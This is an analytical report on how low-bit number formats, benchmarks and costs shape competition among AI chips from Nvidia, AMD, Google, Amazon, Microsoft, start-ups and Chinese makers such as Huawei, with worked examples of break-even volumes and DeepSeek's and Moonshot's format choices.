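The DeepSeek-V3 run took 4.14 minutes on Rubin and 8.03 on the GB300, so Rubin was 1.94 times as fast. These gains are per GPU, so the effect on cost depends on Rubin's price. If Rubin cost 38% more per hour than the GB300, the same premium the B200 carries over the H200, the DeepSeek run would cost 29% less and the two runs with a gain of 1.4 would cost about the same as on the GB300. Nvidia's figures also don't separate the effect of number formats from that of Rubin's faster memory and networking.

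Nvidia reports much larger gains for inference. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports 30 times the throughput per megawatt and a 35-fold lower cost per token than the GB300, based on Nvidia's own measurements on coding agents. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of more than 10-fold per watt on Kimi K3, but the result was provisional and MLCommons had not yet verified it.

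The test conditions help explain that last gain. Both systems had to deliver at least 50 tokens per second to each user. The Rubin system handled 1,024 requests on 32 GPUs, or 32 per GPU. The GB300 system handled 48 requests on 48 GPUs, and a GPU serving one request uses little of its arithmetic capacity. Rubin processed 28 times as many tokens per GPU while drawing 2.5 times the power, so its throughput per watt was 11 times as high. Changing the number format brought at most a 3.3-fold gain in the InferenceX tests above, so most of this gain probably came from memory, networking and software.

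### BitNet on ordinary processors

Ternary models have their best speed results on CPUs, which have far less arithmetic capacity than GPUs. *Bitnet.cpp* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests Microsoft's software for running ternary models on Apple's M2 Ultra and on Intel's i7-13700H laptop processor. The software was up to 6.25 times as fast as running the same model in FP16. Compared with other low-bit software, which is a more realistic alternative, it was up to 2.32 times as fast on the Intel chip and 1.65 times as fast on the Apple chip.

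The best-known result is for a model with 100 billion parameters running on a single CPU. It produced 7.45 tokens per second on the Apple chip and 1.69 on the Intel chip. At those speeds, a million tokens would take about 37 hours on the Apple chip and nearly seven days on the Intel chip.

This model was almost certainly never trained. Wang and colleagues report its speed but no quality scores, and they tested quality on a different model, bitnet_b1_58-large. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* calls Microsoft's 2-billion-parameter model the first open 1-bit model trained at scale, and none of the other 1-bit models it lists has more than 8 billion parameters. A speed test doesn't need trained weights, because the processor does the same amount of work either way. The result therefore shows that one CPU could run a ternary model of that size, but not how good the model's output would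 be.

The trained 2-billion-parameter BitNet model took 29 milliseconds per token on a CPU, or about 34 tokens per second. Full-precision models of 1 to 2 billion parameters took 41 to 124 milliseconds per token. The report gives no speeds for the INT4 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which would be BitNet's closest competitors on a laptop.

The report estimates energy use rather than measuring it. It gives 0.028 joules per token for BitNet and 0.186 to 0.649 for the full-precision models, based on published figures for the energy used per operation, including Horowitz's table. The full-precision estimates all come to about 0.13 joules per gigabyte of weights, so they are almost proportional to model size.

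At these speeds, CPUs pose little threat to GPUs in data centres. At 40 tokens per second, the B200 in NVFP4 costs about $1.39 per million reply tokens, even with the cost of processing prompts included. To match that, a machine producing 7.45 tokens per second would have to cost less than 4 cents an hour, about the price of the electricity for a 250-watt computer at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a ternary rival to GPUs in data centres would need specialised chips.

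### What the benchmarks miss

The cost formula assumes the chip is busy all 3,600 seconds of every hour, but real services have quiet periods. If a B200 running Kimi in NVFP4 is busy half the time, its cost at 40 tokens per second rises from $0.154 to $0.31. At 34% utilisation, it costs as much per token as a fully busy H200.

Large customers negotiate their own prices, which the public figures don't include. An H200 would have to cost $0.48 an hour instead of $1.41 to match the B200's cost per token in NVFP4. That is a steep discount for a new chip, but owners who have already paid for their H200s have only running costs. If electricity and space make up less than 20% of the $1.41, those owners pay under $0.28 an hour, or about $0.09 per million tokens, compared with $0.154 on a new B200.

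So a new format doesn't justify scrapping old GPUs as long as there is demand for their output and power to run them. Data centres short of power are the exception, since a newer chip can produce more tokens from the same power.

Software updates can change a chip's performance faster than anyone can replace the hardware. AMD's MI355X processed about 20 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek V4 Pro when the model came out and 2,256 just 26 days later, according to the InferenceX index. Most of the gain came from replacing slow general-purpose routines, though one of the larger steps was a switch from FP8 to MXFP4 for most of the weights. In the same period, Shan and colleagues found that software alone raised the B200's tokens per megawatt about 1.7-fold, roughly the same gain as NVFP4 gave over FP8 at heavy load.

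Cost per token was still falling in the autumn. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as 40% cheaper to run on the MI355X and 56% cheaper on the B300 than in early-to-mid October, with FP4 on both chips. A May ranking of chips by cost is therefore a weak guide to which is cheapest in December.

The Kimi and MiniMax tests used a single random prompt per request, so the chip had to process every prompt token from scratch. Coding agents resend a long and growing conversation at each step, and Quilici and colleagues found that the key-value cache already held more than 95% of it. They now call the older fixed-length tests an inaccurate measure of real workloads.

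Tests that use mainly new prompts probably overstate the value of native 4-bit circuits to an agent service, because arithmetic is the main limit on speed in those tests. The index lists a 12-fold gain in performance per dollar for the B300 in FP4 over the H100 on agentic work with Qwen 3.5, but that figure also includes the effect of two generations of improvements in memory, networking and software.

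## Number formats in the designs of Nvidia and its rivals

Chip makers choose which number formats a chip will run fast long before they sell it, so a data sheet shows what its maker expected customers to want. Data sheets are weaker evidence of speed, because the rates they list are theoretical peaks that often assume sparsity. They still show clearly that Nvidia has raised its low-bit floating-point rates fastest and has cut back on integers and on the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use. Its larger rivals have mostly ended up with similar formats, so a competitor would find it hard to win customers on number formats alone.

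### Nvidia's formats from the V100 to Rubin

The table gives peak rates for one GPU in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. A format counts as native if the GPU's Tensor Cores calculate in it directly.

| GPU | Lowest native format | Rate in that format | FP16 | FP8 | INT8 | FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | FP16 | 125 | 125 | none | none | 7.8 |
| A100 (2020) | INT4 | 1,248 | 312 | none | 624 | 19.5 |
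| H100 (2022) | FP8, INT8 | 1,979 | 989 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 67 |
| B200 (2024) | FP4 | 9,000 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 37 |
| B300 (2025) | FP4 | 13,500 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 150 | 1.2 |
| Rubin (2026) | FP4 | 35,000 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 250 | 33 |

The A100 row comes from Nvidia's data sheet. Most of the B200 and B300 figures come from Nvidia's comparison of eight-GPU servers, converted to per-GPU figures without sparsity. The B300 in Nvidia's larger GB300 racks runs about a tenth faster. For Rubin, Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second in FP4, but that figure assumes sparsity.

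From the H100 to Rubin, the FP8 rate rose 8.8-fold and the FP16 rate fourfold, while the INT8 rate fell by 87%, leaving Rubin slower in INT8 than the A100 of 2020. Rubin is 3.9 times as fast as the B300 in FP8 but 2.6 times as fast in FP4, and no Nvidia GPU in the table has a native format below 4 bits, so Nvidia is not simply moving to fewer bits.

Nvidia can change its chip designs quickly. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025) reports that the company added Tensor Cores to the V100 only a few months before sending the design for manufacture. A rival that finds a better format therefore can't count on a long head start.

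Data sheets also leave out details that affect accuracy. The H100 nominally adds up FP8 products in FP32, but Patel and Chen report that the circuit keeps only 13 mantissa bits. Developers who train in FP8 have to move the running totals to ordinary circuits periodically to protect accuracy, which makes the chip slower than advertised.

### The retreat from integers

A number format can fail because it comes too early, as INT4 did at Nvidia. The Turing generation added INT8 and INT4 in 2018, and the A100 ran INT4 at four times its FP16 rate. Patel and Chen write that researchers took about four years after Turing to find ways to serve language models in INT4. By then Nvidia had dropped INT4 from the H100's new matrix instructions.

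INT8 lasted longer. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026) puts INT8 throughput at about 165 trillion operations per second on the GB300 version of the B300 and 250 trillion on Rubin, compared with 4,500 trillion on the B200. Wccftech's specification table gives the same Rubin figure, but Nvidia's current Rubin page has no INT8 row.

Nvidia's cut to INT8 speed began with the B300, not with all Blackwell chips. The B200 and H200 both run INT8 as fast as FP8. An earlier version of Matsuoka's paper gave the B200 an INT8 rate of about 155 trillion operations per second, but Chen (2026) pointed out in *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* that this was too low by a factor of about 29.

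Chen also traced what the cut means for a customer who moves a model from an H200 to a B300. The model in his example stores both weights and activations in INT8. Nvidia lists INT8 as a supported format on both chips, so the customer has no obvious reason to expect trouble. But Chen found that support had disappeared from one layer of software after another:

- The B300's instruction set has no integer version of Blackwell's newest matrix instruction. An older instruction still works, at the reduced speed.
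- Nvidia's own library of matrix routines, CUTLASS, builds FP8 and FP4 routines for the B300 but skips the INT8 ones that use the new instruction.
- vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, accepts the model and loads all of it, then stops with an error at the first calculation.
- SGLang, another serving program, has a built-in INT8 routine that goes no further than the H100's generation.

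A vLLM setting that switches to a different set of routines may avoid the error. Chen tested the switch on an older GPU and published no speed measurements, so the speed of INT8 on a B300 is unknown. Converting the model to FP8 is easier and uses the same amount of memory.

Nvidia's cut to integer arithmetic goes against the findings of the Hong Kong and ByteDance study, in which block-scaled INT8 beat MXFP8. A rival that supports block-scaled INT8 could gain only a small advantage, because the two formats were so close in quality. The cut doesn't affect W4A16 models such as Kimi-K2.5, which don't use integer arithmetic.

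4-bit integers also bring no extra speed on AMD's MI355X. Its data sheet lists INT4 at the same rate as INT8, according to Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026) in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*.

### The cost to scientific users

Climate models, fluid simulations and similar programs usually calculate in FP64, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Nvidia cut its GPUs' peak FP64 rate from 67 trillion operations per second on the H100 to 37 trillion on the B200 and 1.2 trillion on the B300. Rubin raises it to 33 trillion.

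The B300's FP64 rate is so low that arithmetic now limits programs that were once limited by memory bandwidth. Matsuoka's example is a stencil, a calculation that updates each point of a grid from its neighbours. A stencil does about half an operation per byte it reads, so the B300's memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second could supply data for 4 trillion operations per second. The GPU's FP64 circuits can do about a third of that.

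Programmers can get around part of the problem by building FP64 results from low-bit calculations. The leading method, Ozaki scheme II, scales the numbers to large integers and replaces each one with its remainders after division by several small numbers. The GPU multiplies the remainders in a low-bit format, and the program combines the results into the full product.

For example, dividing 17 by 7, 11 and 13 leaves remainders of 3, 6 and 4, and dividing 23 by the same numbers leaves 2, 1 and 10. Multiplying the matching remainders gives 6, 6 and 40, and dividing 40 by 13 leaves 1. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with remainders 6, 6 and 1 is 391, which is 17 × 23.

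Matsuoka's version uses 12 divisors and needs 37 FP8 multiplications for each FP64 one. That would still allow about 135 trillion FP64 operations per second on the B300 and 473 trillion on Rubin. Mazumder and his co-authors later found a version that needs only 30 FP8 matrix multiplications. In their tests on a B300, an FP4 version ran up to 83 times as fast as native FP64, or around 100 trillion operations per second if the native circuits reach their rated speed.

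These gains apply to multiplying large matrices, but much scientific computing uses other operations. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) examines the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which simulations use to split a signal into waves. On a B300, the emulated version would take an estimated 63 to 87 milliseconds and native FP64 would take 116, although the chip's memory is fast enough for 12.9 milliseconds. The bottleneck in the emulated version is the large number of ordinary integer steps needed to convert the numbers into remainders and back. For the same reason, Matsuoka expects sparse matrix calculations, in which most entries are zero, to run better on the remaining FP64 circuits for now.

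Nvidia has made FP64 emulation part of its product and promotes it as matching or exceeding the accuracy of standard FP64. AMD is less committed to emulation, and Matsuoka cites AMD's plans for the MI430X as a sign that not every vendor thinks emulation is enough. A laboratory that depends on Fourier transforms may well have reason to switch suppliers. But data-centre AI brings in so much of Nvidia's revenue that losing some scientific customers would barely affect its financial results.

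The B300 is close to being a specialised AI accelerator. Nvidia cut back INT8 and FP64 on it, giving up some of the generality that separates a GPU from a TPU. This makes it harder for specialised chips to gain an advantage by omitting features.

### Google, Amazon, Microsoft and AMD

Google started with integers and later moved to floating point. Its first TPU, which it began using in 2015, had 65,536 multiply-add units for 8-bit integers and could only run models that had already been trained. The second generation, in 2017, used BF16 because it was also built for training, which needs a much wider range of values. Ironwood, the seventh generation, added FP8 in 2025, three years after Nvidia adopted it. It reaches about 4,600 trillion operations per second in that format, close to Nvidia's B200 and B300.

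Microsoft's chips show the risk of choosing an unusual format. Its Maia 100 used block-scaled numbers of 6 and 9 bits, which few released models use. For the Maia 200, which it announced in January 2026, Microsoft chose FP8 and FP4. It says the chip performs more than 5,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and more than 10,000 trillion in FP4.

Amazon's Trainium3, introduced in December 2025, does about 2,500 trillion operations per second in FP8. The company has said that Trainium4 will be at least three times as fast in FP8 and six times as fast in FP4. The larger planned increase for FP4 suggests that Amazon thinks its chips lag more in 4-bit speed than in 8-bit speed.

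AMD's number formats are the closest to Nvidia's. The MI355X runs FP4 natively, and Patel and Chen note that it is twice as fast in FP6 as in FP8 because its FP6 units share circuits with FP4. On Nvidia's Blackwell, FP6 and FP8 run at the same speed. For its next chip, the MI455X, AMD has announced 40,000 trillion operations per second in FP4, slightly more than Rubin's rate without sparsity.

All four companies have converged on 8-bit or 4-bit floating point, so the formats are weak evidence that low precision favours Nvidia's rivals. Where a rival has a cost advantage, as Google's TPU did in the FP8 tests, it must come mostly from other factors, such as the price of the chip or the way it moves data.

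### Start-ups that bet on a format or a fixed design

Smaller companies have made more extreme choices. The table shows what each one has fixed in its design and how far it had progressed by the date given.

| Company | What the design commits to | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Weights in fast on-chip memory, with every step scheduled in advance | $20 billion deal with Nvidia, December 2025 |
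| Taalas | One particular model, built into the circuits | First chip shown, February 2026 |
| Etched | Transformers, the design behind most language models | Valued at $5 billion but not yet shipping, mid-2026 |
| Tensordyne | Logarithmic numbers | No chip manufactured yet, mid-2026 |
| d-Matrix | Block-scaled integers, calculated inside the memory | Raised $275 million, November 2025 |
| MatX | Large language models only | Raised $500 million, February 2026 |
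| Tenstorrent | Programmable cores built on an open instruction set | Valued at $3.2 billion, with $150 million in contracts, mid-2026 |

The mid-2026 positions come from *The AI ASIC Market, Part 5*, by Philpot and San Miguel. They work for Luxor Technology, which serves Bitcoin miners, and their article encourages miners to move into AI infrastructure, so their optimism about custom chips should be treated with some caution.

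Tensordyne and d-Matrix depend most directly on number formats. Tensordyne has to show that its circuits can add logarithmic numbers efficiently, which Nvidia's Bill Dally warned is difficult. Until it has a chip, its evidence consists of simulations. d-Matrix has better evidence, though the Hong Kong and ByteDance tests clearly favoured block-scaled integers only at 8 bits.

Taalas went furthest, with a first chip that contains the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and can run no other large model. The chip mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which Taalas acknowledged lowered the quality of the answers. The company said its next generation would use a standard 4-bit floating-point format. So even a company that builds a separate chip for each model found an unusual number format hard to justify.

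Groq is the clearest commercial success of the group, and Nvidia now has its technology. Groq described the deal as a non-exclusive licence under which its founder and other staff moved to Nvidia, but Philpot and San Miguel treat it as an acquisition. They also mention an antitrust inquiry into it by US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal.

Groq's chips were attractive because they produce each token quickly, which depends much more on on-chip memory than on number format. Nvidia now sells the Groq 3 as part of its own platform. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists it as one of the platform's three computing chips, beside the Rubin GPU and the Vera CPU. Nvidia projects that adding Groq racks will give up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on models with trillions of parameters. According to Philpot and San Miguel, Nvidia advises giving Groq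 chips about a quarter of a data centre's capacity. If a specialised design takes work away from GPUs in these data centres, Nvidia will still collect the revenue.

### When a specialised chip pays

Designing an advanced chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars before the first one works. A company recovers that cost only if each chip saves enough compared with buying GPUs for the same work:

break-even volume = design cost / saving per chip

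If the design costs $500 million and each chip saves $5,000, the company breaks even at 100,000 chips. It would lose $250 million at 50,000 chips and gain $4.5 billion at a million.

The largest buyers can easily reach high volumes. At Broadcom's estimated pace in the third quarter of 2026, Google gets 100,000 TPUs in less than two weeks. Spread over that quarter's chips, a $500 million design would cost $625 per chip. Tenstorrent's contracts total $150 million, which would not cover a $500 million design even if all of it were profit. Start-ups can raise the money, as MatX has, but few have found customers on the scale they need.

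The formula also helps compare reasons for designing a chip. Suppose a GPU sells for $30,000 and costs Nvidia about a quarter of that to make, in line with its margins. A buyer who could get an equivalent chip made for $10,000 would save $20,000 on each and break even at 25,000 chips. If the only saving came from smaller arithmetic circuits that cut production cost by a tenth, it would be $750 per chip, and the buyer would need about 667,000 chips to break even. Avoiding Nvidia's margin is therefore a much stronger reason to build a chip than using a more efficient number format. Nvidia could weaken that reason by lowering its prices.

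Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth added the effect of time in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). A specialised chip keeps its advantage only until general chips catch up, so when general chips improve quickly, the buyer has little time to earn back the design cost. Thompson and Spanuth argued that specialised chips became more attractive as ordinary processors improved more slowly.

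If a specialised chip costs $10,000 and does work that would need $15,000 of GPUs, it initially saves $5,000. The saving shrinks as GPUs get cheaper for the same work, and it reaches zero when the GPU cost falls to $10,000. If the company buys chips at a steady rate until then, it saves only about $2,330 per chip on average, so it needs about 214,000 chips to break even instead of 100,000. The faster GPUs improve, the less time the company has to use those chips.

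| Yearly fall in the GPU cost of the same work | Time until the saving is gone | Chips needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 years | 56,000 |
| 30% | 1.1 years | 189,000 |
| 50% | 7 months | 367,000 |

The table's figures are for a specialised chip that is ready on the first day. If the chip takes two years to design and GPU costs fall 30% a year, the same work will need only $7,350 of GPUs by the time the chip arrives, and the chip will have lost its advantage.

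A chip tied to one number format can also fall behind GPUs that improve by adopting a new one. In the InferenceX test on Kimi, the B200 in NVFP4 cost about a third as much per token as the H200, so an 8-bit chip that cost half as much per token as the H200 would still have been more expensive than the B200.

The format may also go out of use. If there is a 60% chance that developers will still use it when the chip is ready, and the chip is worthless otherwise, the expected saving falls from $5,000 to $3,000 per chip and the break-even volume rises from 100,000 to about 167,000. INT4's history on Nvidia's chips suggests that a risk of this size is realistic. Nvidia could absorb the mistake because the same GPUs also ran FP16 and INT8. A ternary chip without multipliers would have no such alternative formats, and the developers of the leading models would first have to train with ternary weights.

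The model leaves out some reasons to build a chip anyway. A large buyer may want one to secure supply when GPUs are scarce, or to negotiate lower prices with Nvidia. Google and Amazon also update their designs every year or two, which keeps their chips from becoming outdated but adds the cost of each new design. These reasons favour companies with steady demand of their own, and help explain why hyperscalers have been more successful with custom chips than start-ups have.

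### Do formats lock customers in?

Nvidia developed the open MX standard with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm, according to the slides of *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, but NVFP4 is Nvidia's own format. Blackwell runs NVFP4 and MXFP4 at the same peak rate, so a developer can serve both Nvidia and AMD customers by releasing a model in MXFP4. Releasing it only in NVFP4 gives Nvidia's customers an advantage.

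The size of that advantage depends on how easily models can be converted between the formats. Anyone with the original 16-bit weights can produce either format, so a model's developer is not locked in. Conversion is a problem for users who have only a 4-bit version, because rounding has already discarded some of the information.

Converting weights from MXFP4 to NVFP4 can leave their values unchanged, because each MXFP4 block splits into two NVFP4 blocks and NVFP4 can normally store the same scale factors. For example, if MXFP4 has rounded a weight of 0.90 to 4 × 0.25 = 1.00, NVFP4 can store the same 4 and 0.25.

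Converting a model from Nvidia's NVFP4 to MXFP4 usually loses accuracy, because MXFP4 lacks NVFP4's finer scale factors and the weights have to be rounded again. A finished model is therefore easier to move to Nvidia's format than away from it.

takumar24, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, published *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-NVFP4-FP8*, a conversion of a Chinese model that its developer had already released in quantized form. The table compares some of the scores.

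| Test | Original release | NVFP4 version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.10 | 78.39 |
| School maths (GSM8K, without reasoning) | 96.99 | 94.07 |
| Harder maths (MATH-500, with reasoning) | 91.67 | 89.87 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 52.92 | 72.08 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 51.81 | 48.00 |

The drop on MMLU means about 55% more wrong answers. takumar24 attributes it to the earlier quantization and the differences between MXFP4 and NVFP4, and suggests that more careful methods would recover some of the loss. The large gain on AIME is suspicious, since rounding can't make a model better at mathematics. Test settings or chance must explain some of the differences, so the scores are weak evidence of how much conversion reduces accuracy.

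Nvidia's own conversion of DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better, scoring about as well as the FP8 version. Good results seem to need careful calibration by skilled staff. That favours Nvidia, which prepares such versions itself, but a large customer or a rival could hire people to do the same work.

takumar24 also needed special development versions of two programs, one to convert the model and one to run it. Software is a stronger tie than the format. Constellation Research's *Nvidia highlights algorithmic research as it moves to FP4* quotes Nvidia's Dave Salvator on this in 2024: "It's one thing to claim you have FP4 support in your chip." Making it work in real applications, he said, had taken a substantial amount of work that was still going on. A rival has to repeat much of that work. The MI355X's hundredfold speedup on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows both how far behind the software can start and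 how fast it can catch up.

Some of this software is open to everyone. Chen found that SGLang's tuning files for FP8 include settings for AMD's MI300X and MI325X as well as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200. His INT8 audit shows that Nvidia doesn't always protect its customers' investments. Nvidia promises that code written for Blackwell will carry over to Rubin, but INT8, which was fast on the B200, is no longer fast on the B300.

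Rivals could also copy NVFP4 or design an equivalent, as Huawei did with HiFloat4, but copying may carry legal risk. In January 2024 Patel reported that Google faced a claim of $1.6 billion to $5.2 billion for allegedly infringing the rights of BF16's creator. Google settled the case later that month.

Nvidia's links between chips tie customers to the company more strongly than its number formats do. Its NVLink Fusion programme lets other companies build these high-speed links into their own processors. Philpot and San Miguel describe this as giving up some hardware sales to keep customers inside Nvidia's system. Amazon plans to support NVLink in Trainium4, so a data centre that replaces its GPUs with Amazon's chips may still pay Nvidia for the network that joins them.

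## The formats that model developers choose, and the case of China

A chip's number formats help its maker only if developers release models that use them. Two Chinese developers have publicly explained their choices. Moonshot's Kimi models use a format that suits Nvidia's older GPUs. DeepSeek announced a format that it linked to Chinese chips, and Chinese chip stocks rose sharply the next day.

Case studies like these can show why a developer chose a format and what happened afterwards, and one counterexample is enough to disprove a sweeping claim. But they can't measure how much a format added to a chip maker's sales, because there is no second Chinese market to compare with, one that has the same companies but no export controls, or the same controls but different formats.

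### Kimi's INT4 weights

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with INT4 weights, and used INT4 again for K2.5 and K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, rounding often causes a large drop in performance in models that reason at length, because they generate very long outputs. Moonshot therefore used quantization-aware training during post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and to reason. It rounded only the weights in the mixture-of-experts parts of the model, and reports roughly twice the generation speed.

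The chip still multiplied in 16 bits, so the speedup must come from moving and storing less data. If reading the weights were the only limit, cutting them from 8 bits to 4 would double the speed, and cutting them from 16 bits to 4 would quadruple it. In the model's documentation, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot calls the saving lossless. But Moonshot ran all its published benchmarks in INT4, so there are no 16-bit scores to compare them with.

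A Moonshot engineer gave two reasons for preferring INT4 to FP4. INT4 suits GPUs older than Blackwell, which have no FP4 circuits, and it represents weights as well as FP4 does when 32 numbers share a scale factor.

Nvidia's list of supported hardware in *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* includes the H100 and H200 as well as Blackwell GPUs, which supports the hardware argument. The accuracy argument seems to contradict Chen and Wu's tests, in which 4-bit integers with blocks of 32 did worse than FP4 on all 12 models. But unlike Moonshot, Chen and Wu rounded activations as well as weights, used power-of-two scale factors, and did no retraining.

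With finer scale factors, the same study puts the crossover between INT4 and FP4 at a crest factor of 2.39. If the weights in a block of 32 follow a bell curve, the largest is typically about 2.3 times the root-mean-square size, just below the crossover. The two formats should therefore be about equally accurate for weights alone, as the engineer said.

Nvidia soon converted K2 Thinking to its own format, NVFP4, and published *Kimi K2.5 NVFP4* (2026) on 2 February. Moving to FP4 eliminated the cost advantage that AMD's MI355X had over the B200 in SemiAnalysis' INT4 tests. A developer's choice of format can therefore favour a rival of Nvidia, but only until someone converts the model, which Nvidia has the staff to do quickly.

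Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits its weights take up 1,400 GB before scale factors, nearly the whole memory of eight B200s. VESSL AI has published a compromise between the two approaches, *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, which combines 4-bit weights with FP8 activations. The H100 and H200 have FP8 circuits, so on those chips the scheme can speed up the arithmetic as well as save memory.

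### What DeepSeek announced in August 2025

DeepSeek released its V3.1 model on 21 August 2025 and wrote that the parameters used "UE8M0 FP8 Scale". It then commented that the format was "designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips", according to the newsletter post *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* by Geopolitechs.

UE8M0 is a format for scale factors, while the model's weights were in ordinary FP8. The name UE8M0 stands for unsigned, 8 exponent bits and 0 mantissa bits, so its values are always powers of two. A stored value of E, from 0 to 254, represents 2^(E − 127). For example, a scale factor of 0.25, or 2⁻², is stored as 125.

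Scaling by a power of two takes little computation because the chip only has to add exponents. Multiplying 1.75 × 2³ by 2⁻² gives 1.75 × 2¹, with the mantissa unchanged. But power-of-two scale factors are coarse, which also made MXFP4 less accurate than NVFP4. This matters less in FP8, whose wider range can tolerate a scale factor that is off by up to a factor of two.

The open MX standard, which dates from 2023, uses UE8M0 for its scale factors. Nvidia helped to write the standard, and its Blackwell GPUs run MXFP8 natively. DeepSeek therefore probably meant that the coming Chinese chips would support the standard and that it was preparing its models for them. It can't have meant that UE8M0 was a Chinese invention or that the format would shut Nvidia out.

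Geopolitechs notes that most Chinese chips at the time calculated natively only in FP16, so they gained no speed from FP8. Exceptions included Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and 690 and Moore Threads' MUSA chips.

### The rise in Cambricon's shares

Shares in Cambricon, a Beijing AI chip designer, rose 20% in Shanghai on Friday 22 August, as Jiang reported in *DeepSeek's 'UE8M0 FP8' innovation seen as boost for China's AI self-sufficiency*. In Hong Kong, the contract chip manufacturers Hua Hong and SMIC rose 18% and 10%. Cao, in *DeepSeek's V3.1 model emerges as 'key pillar' for China's chip self-sufficiency*, quotes two enthusiastic brokers, Huatai Securities on a "booming domestic computing power chain" and Haitong Securities on an "independent and controllable AI ecosystem".

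The jump is weak evidence about number formats. DeepSeek had not named a chip vendor or said whether the chips were for training or inference. Cambricon's shares had already more than doubled since July, and more than 2,800 mainland stocks rose that day. Hua Hong and SMIC make chips to other companies' designs, so their business hardly depends on which scale format a model uses. Investors seem to have been buying Chinese chip makers in general. The size of Cambricon's rise isn't informative either, because the exchange capped its daily gain at 20%.

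One technical claim from that week was misleading. Cao reports that UE8M0 was said to cut memory use by up to 75%, and Geopolitechs gives the same figure for memory bandwidth. Going from 32 bits to 8 saves 75%, but developers of large models had long since stopped relying on 32-bit numbers, and DeepSeek had already trained its V3 model of December 2024 mostly in FP8. Storing a scale factor in 8 bits instead of 32 also saves 75%, but that saving applies only to the scale factors. A block of 32 FP8 numbers with its scale factor shrinks from 288 bits to 264, or 8%.

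### DeepSeek V4 and the Ascend 950

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. The model is divided partly into experts, only a few of which run for each token. It stores the experts in MXFP4 and the rest of the model in FP8. V4 Pro's 1.65 trillion parameters would take up 1,650 GB if all of them were in FP8 and about 877 GB if all were in MXFP4. The actual size should be much closer to the lower figure because experts hold most of the weights in this kind of model.

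MXFP4 uses UE8M0 scale factors, so V4 followed the approach that DeepSeek had announced with V3.1. The chips arrived as well. Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. The 950PR, designed mainly for processing prompts, does 2,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 and has 128 GB of memory, according to Epoch AI. Its FP4 speed is 22% of the B200's and 6% of Rubin's.

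Within hours of V4's release, Huawei announced that its entire line of Ascend SuperNodes, systems that link many chips, could run the model, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence adapted V4 Flash almost as quickly to more than eight chip architectures, including those of Hygon and Moore Threads, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026). An open format benefits every vendor that supports it, so DeepSeek's choice gave no Chinese chip maker an advantage over the others.

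Huawei's chips also had a role in V4's training, though Quartz (2026) reports that nobody outside the companies knows how large it was. A Huawei-led team later post-trained DeepSeek's largest V4 model on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The 910C reached roughly 60% of an H100's inference speed in DeepSeek's tests. It is older than the 950, so the post-training did not use the 950's FP4 circuits.

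Chinese developers had used home-grown chips for serious work even before V4. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists several cases:

- Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could run DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the day of its release.
- Baidu trained its Qianfan-VL models on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips.
- Ant Group optimised training on Chinese chips until it came close to the speed of Nvidia's H800, and cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens by about 20%.

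These examples disprove the idea that Chinese chips needed 4-bit arithmetic to be usable. They leave open how much it helped.

### Live traffic on Huawei's chips

The best evidence that FP4-capable Chinese chips work in a commercial service came on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950. The company said the system was already carrying substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also released figures from a two-hour period, and *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives them in more detail for the 950DT, the other version of the chip.

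| Measure | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|
| Average prompt | 98,440 tokens |
| Prompt tokens already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Speed of each reply | 137.9 tokens per second |
| Prompt tokens processed per chip at full load, cached tokens excluded | 26,030 per second |
| Revenue per chip at off-peak prices | about 118 yuan ($18) an hour |

V4.1 Flash replies to users at 138 tokens per second, well above the 40 tokens per second used in much of the Kimi cost comparison, although it is a smaller model than Kimi.

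Because of the high cache rate, the chip had to process only about 2,800 of the more than 98,000 prompt tokens in each request. Reading the stored conversation and generating the reply depend mainly on memory, so the snapshot is a poor test of the chip's FP4 arithmetic, and the 4-bit weights help mostly because they are smaller.

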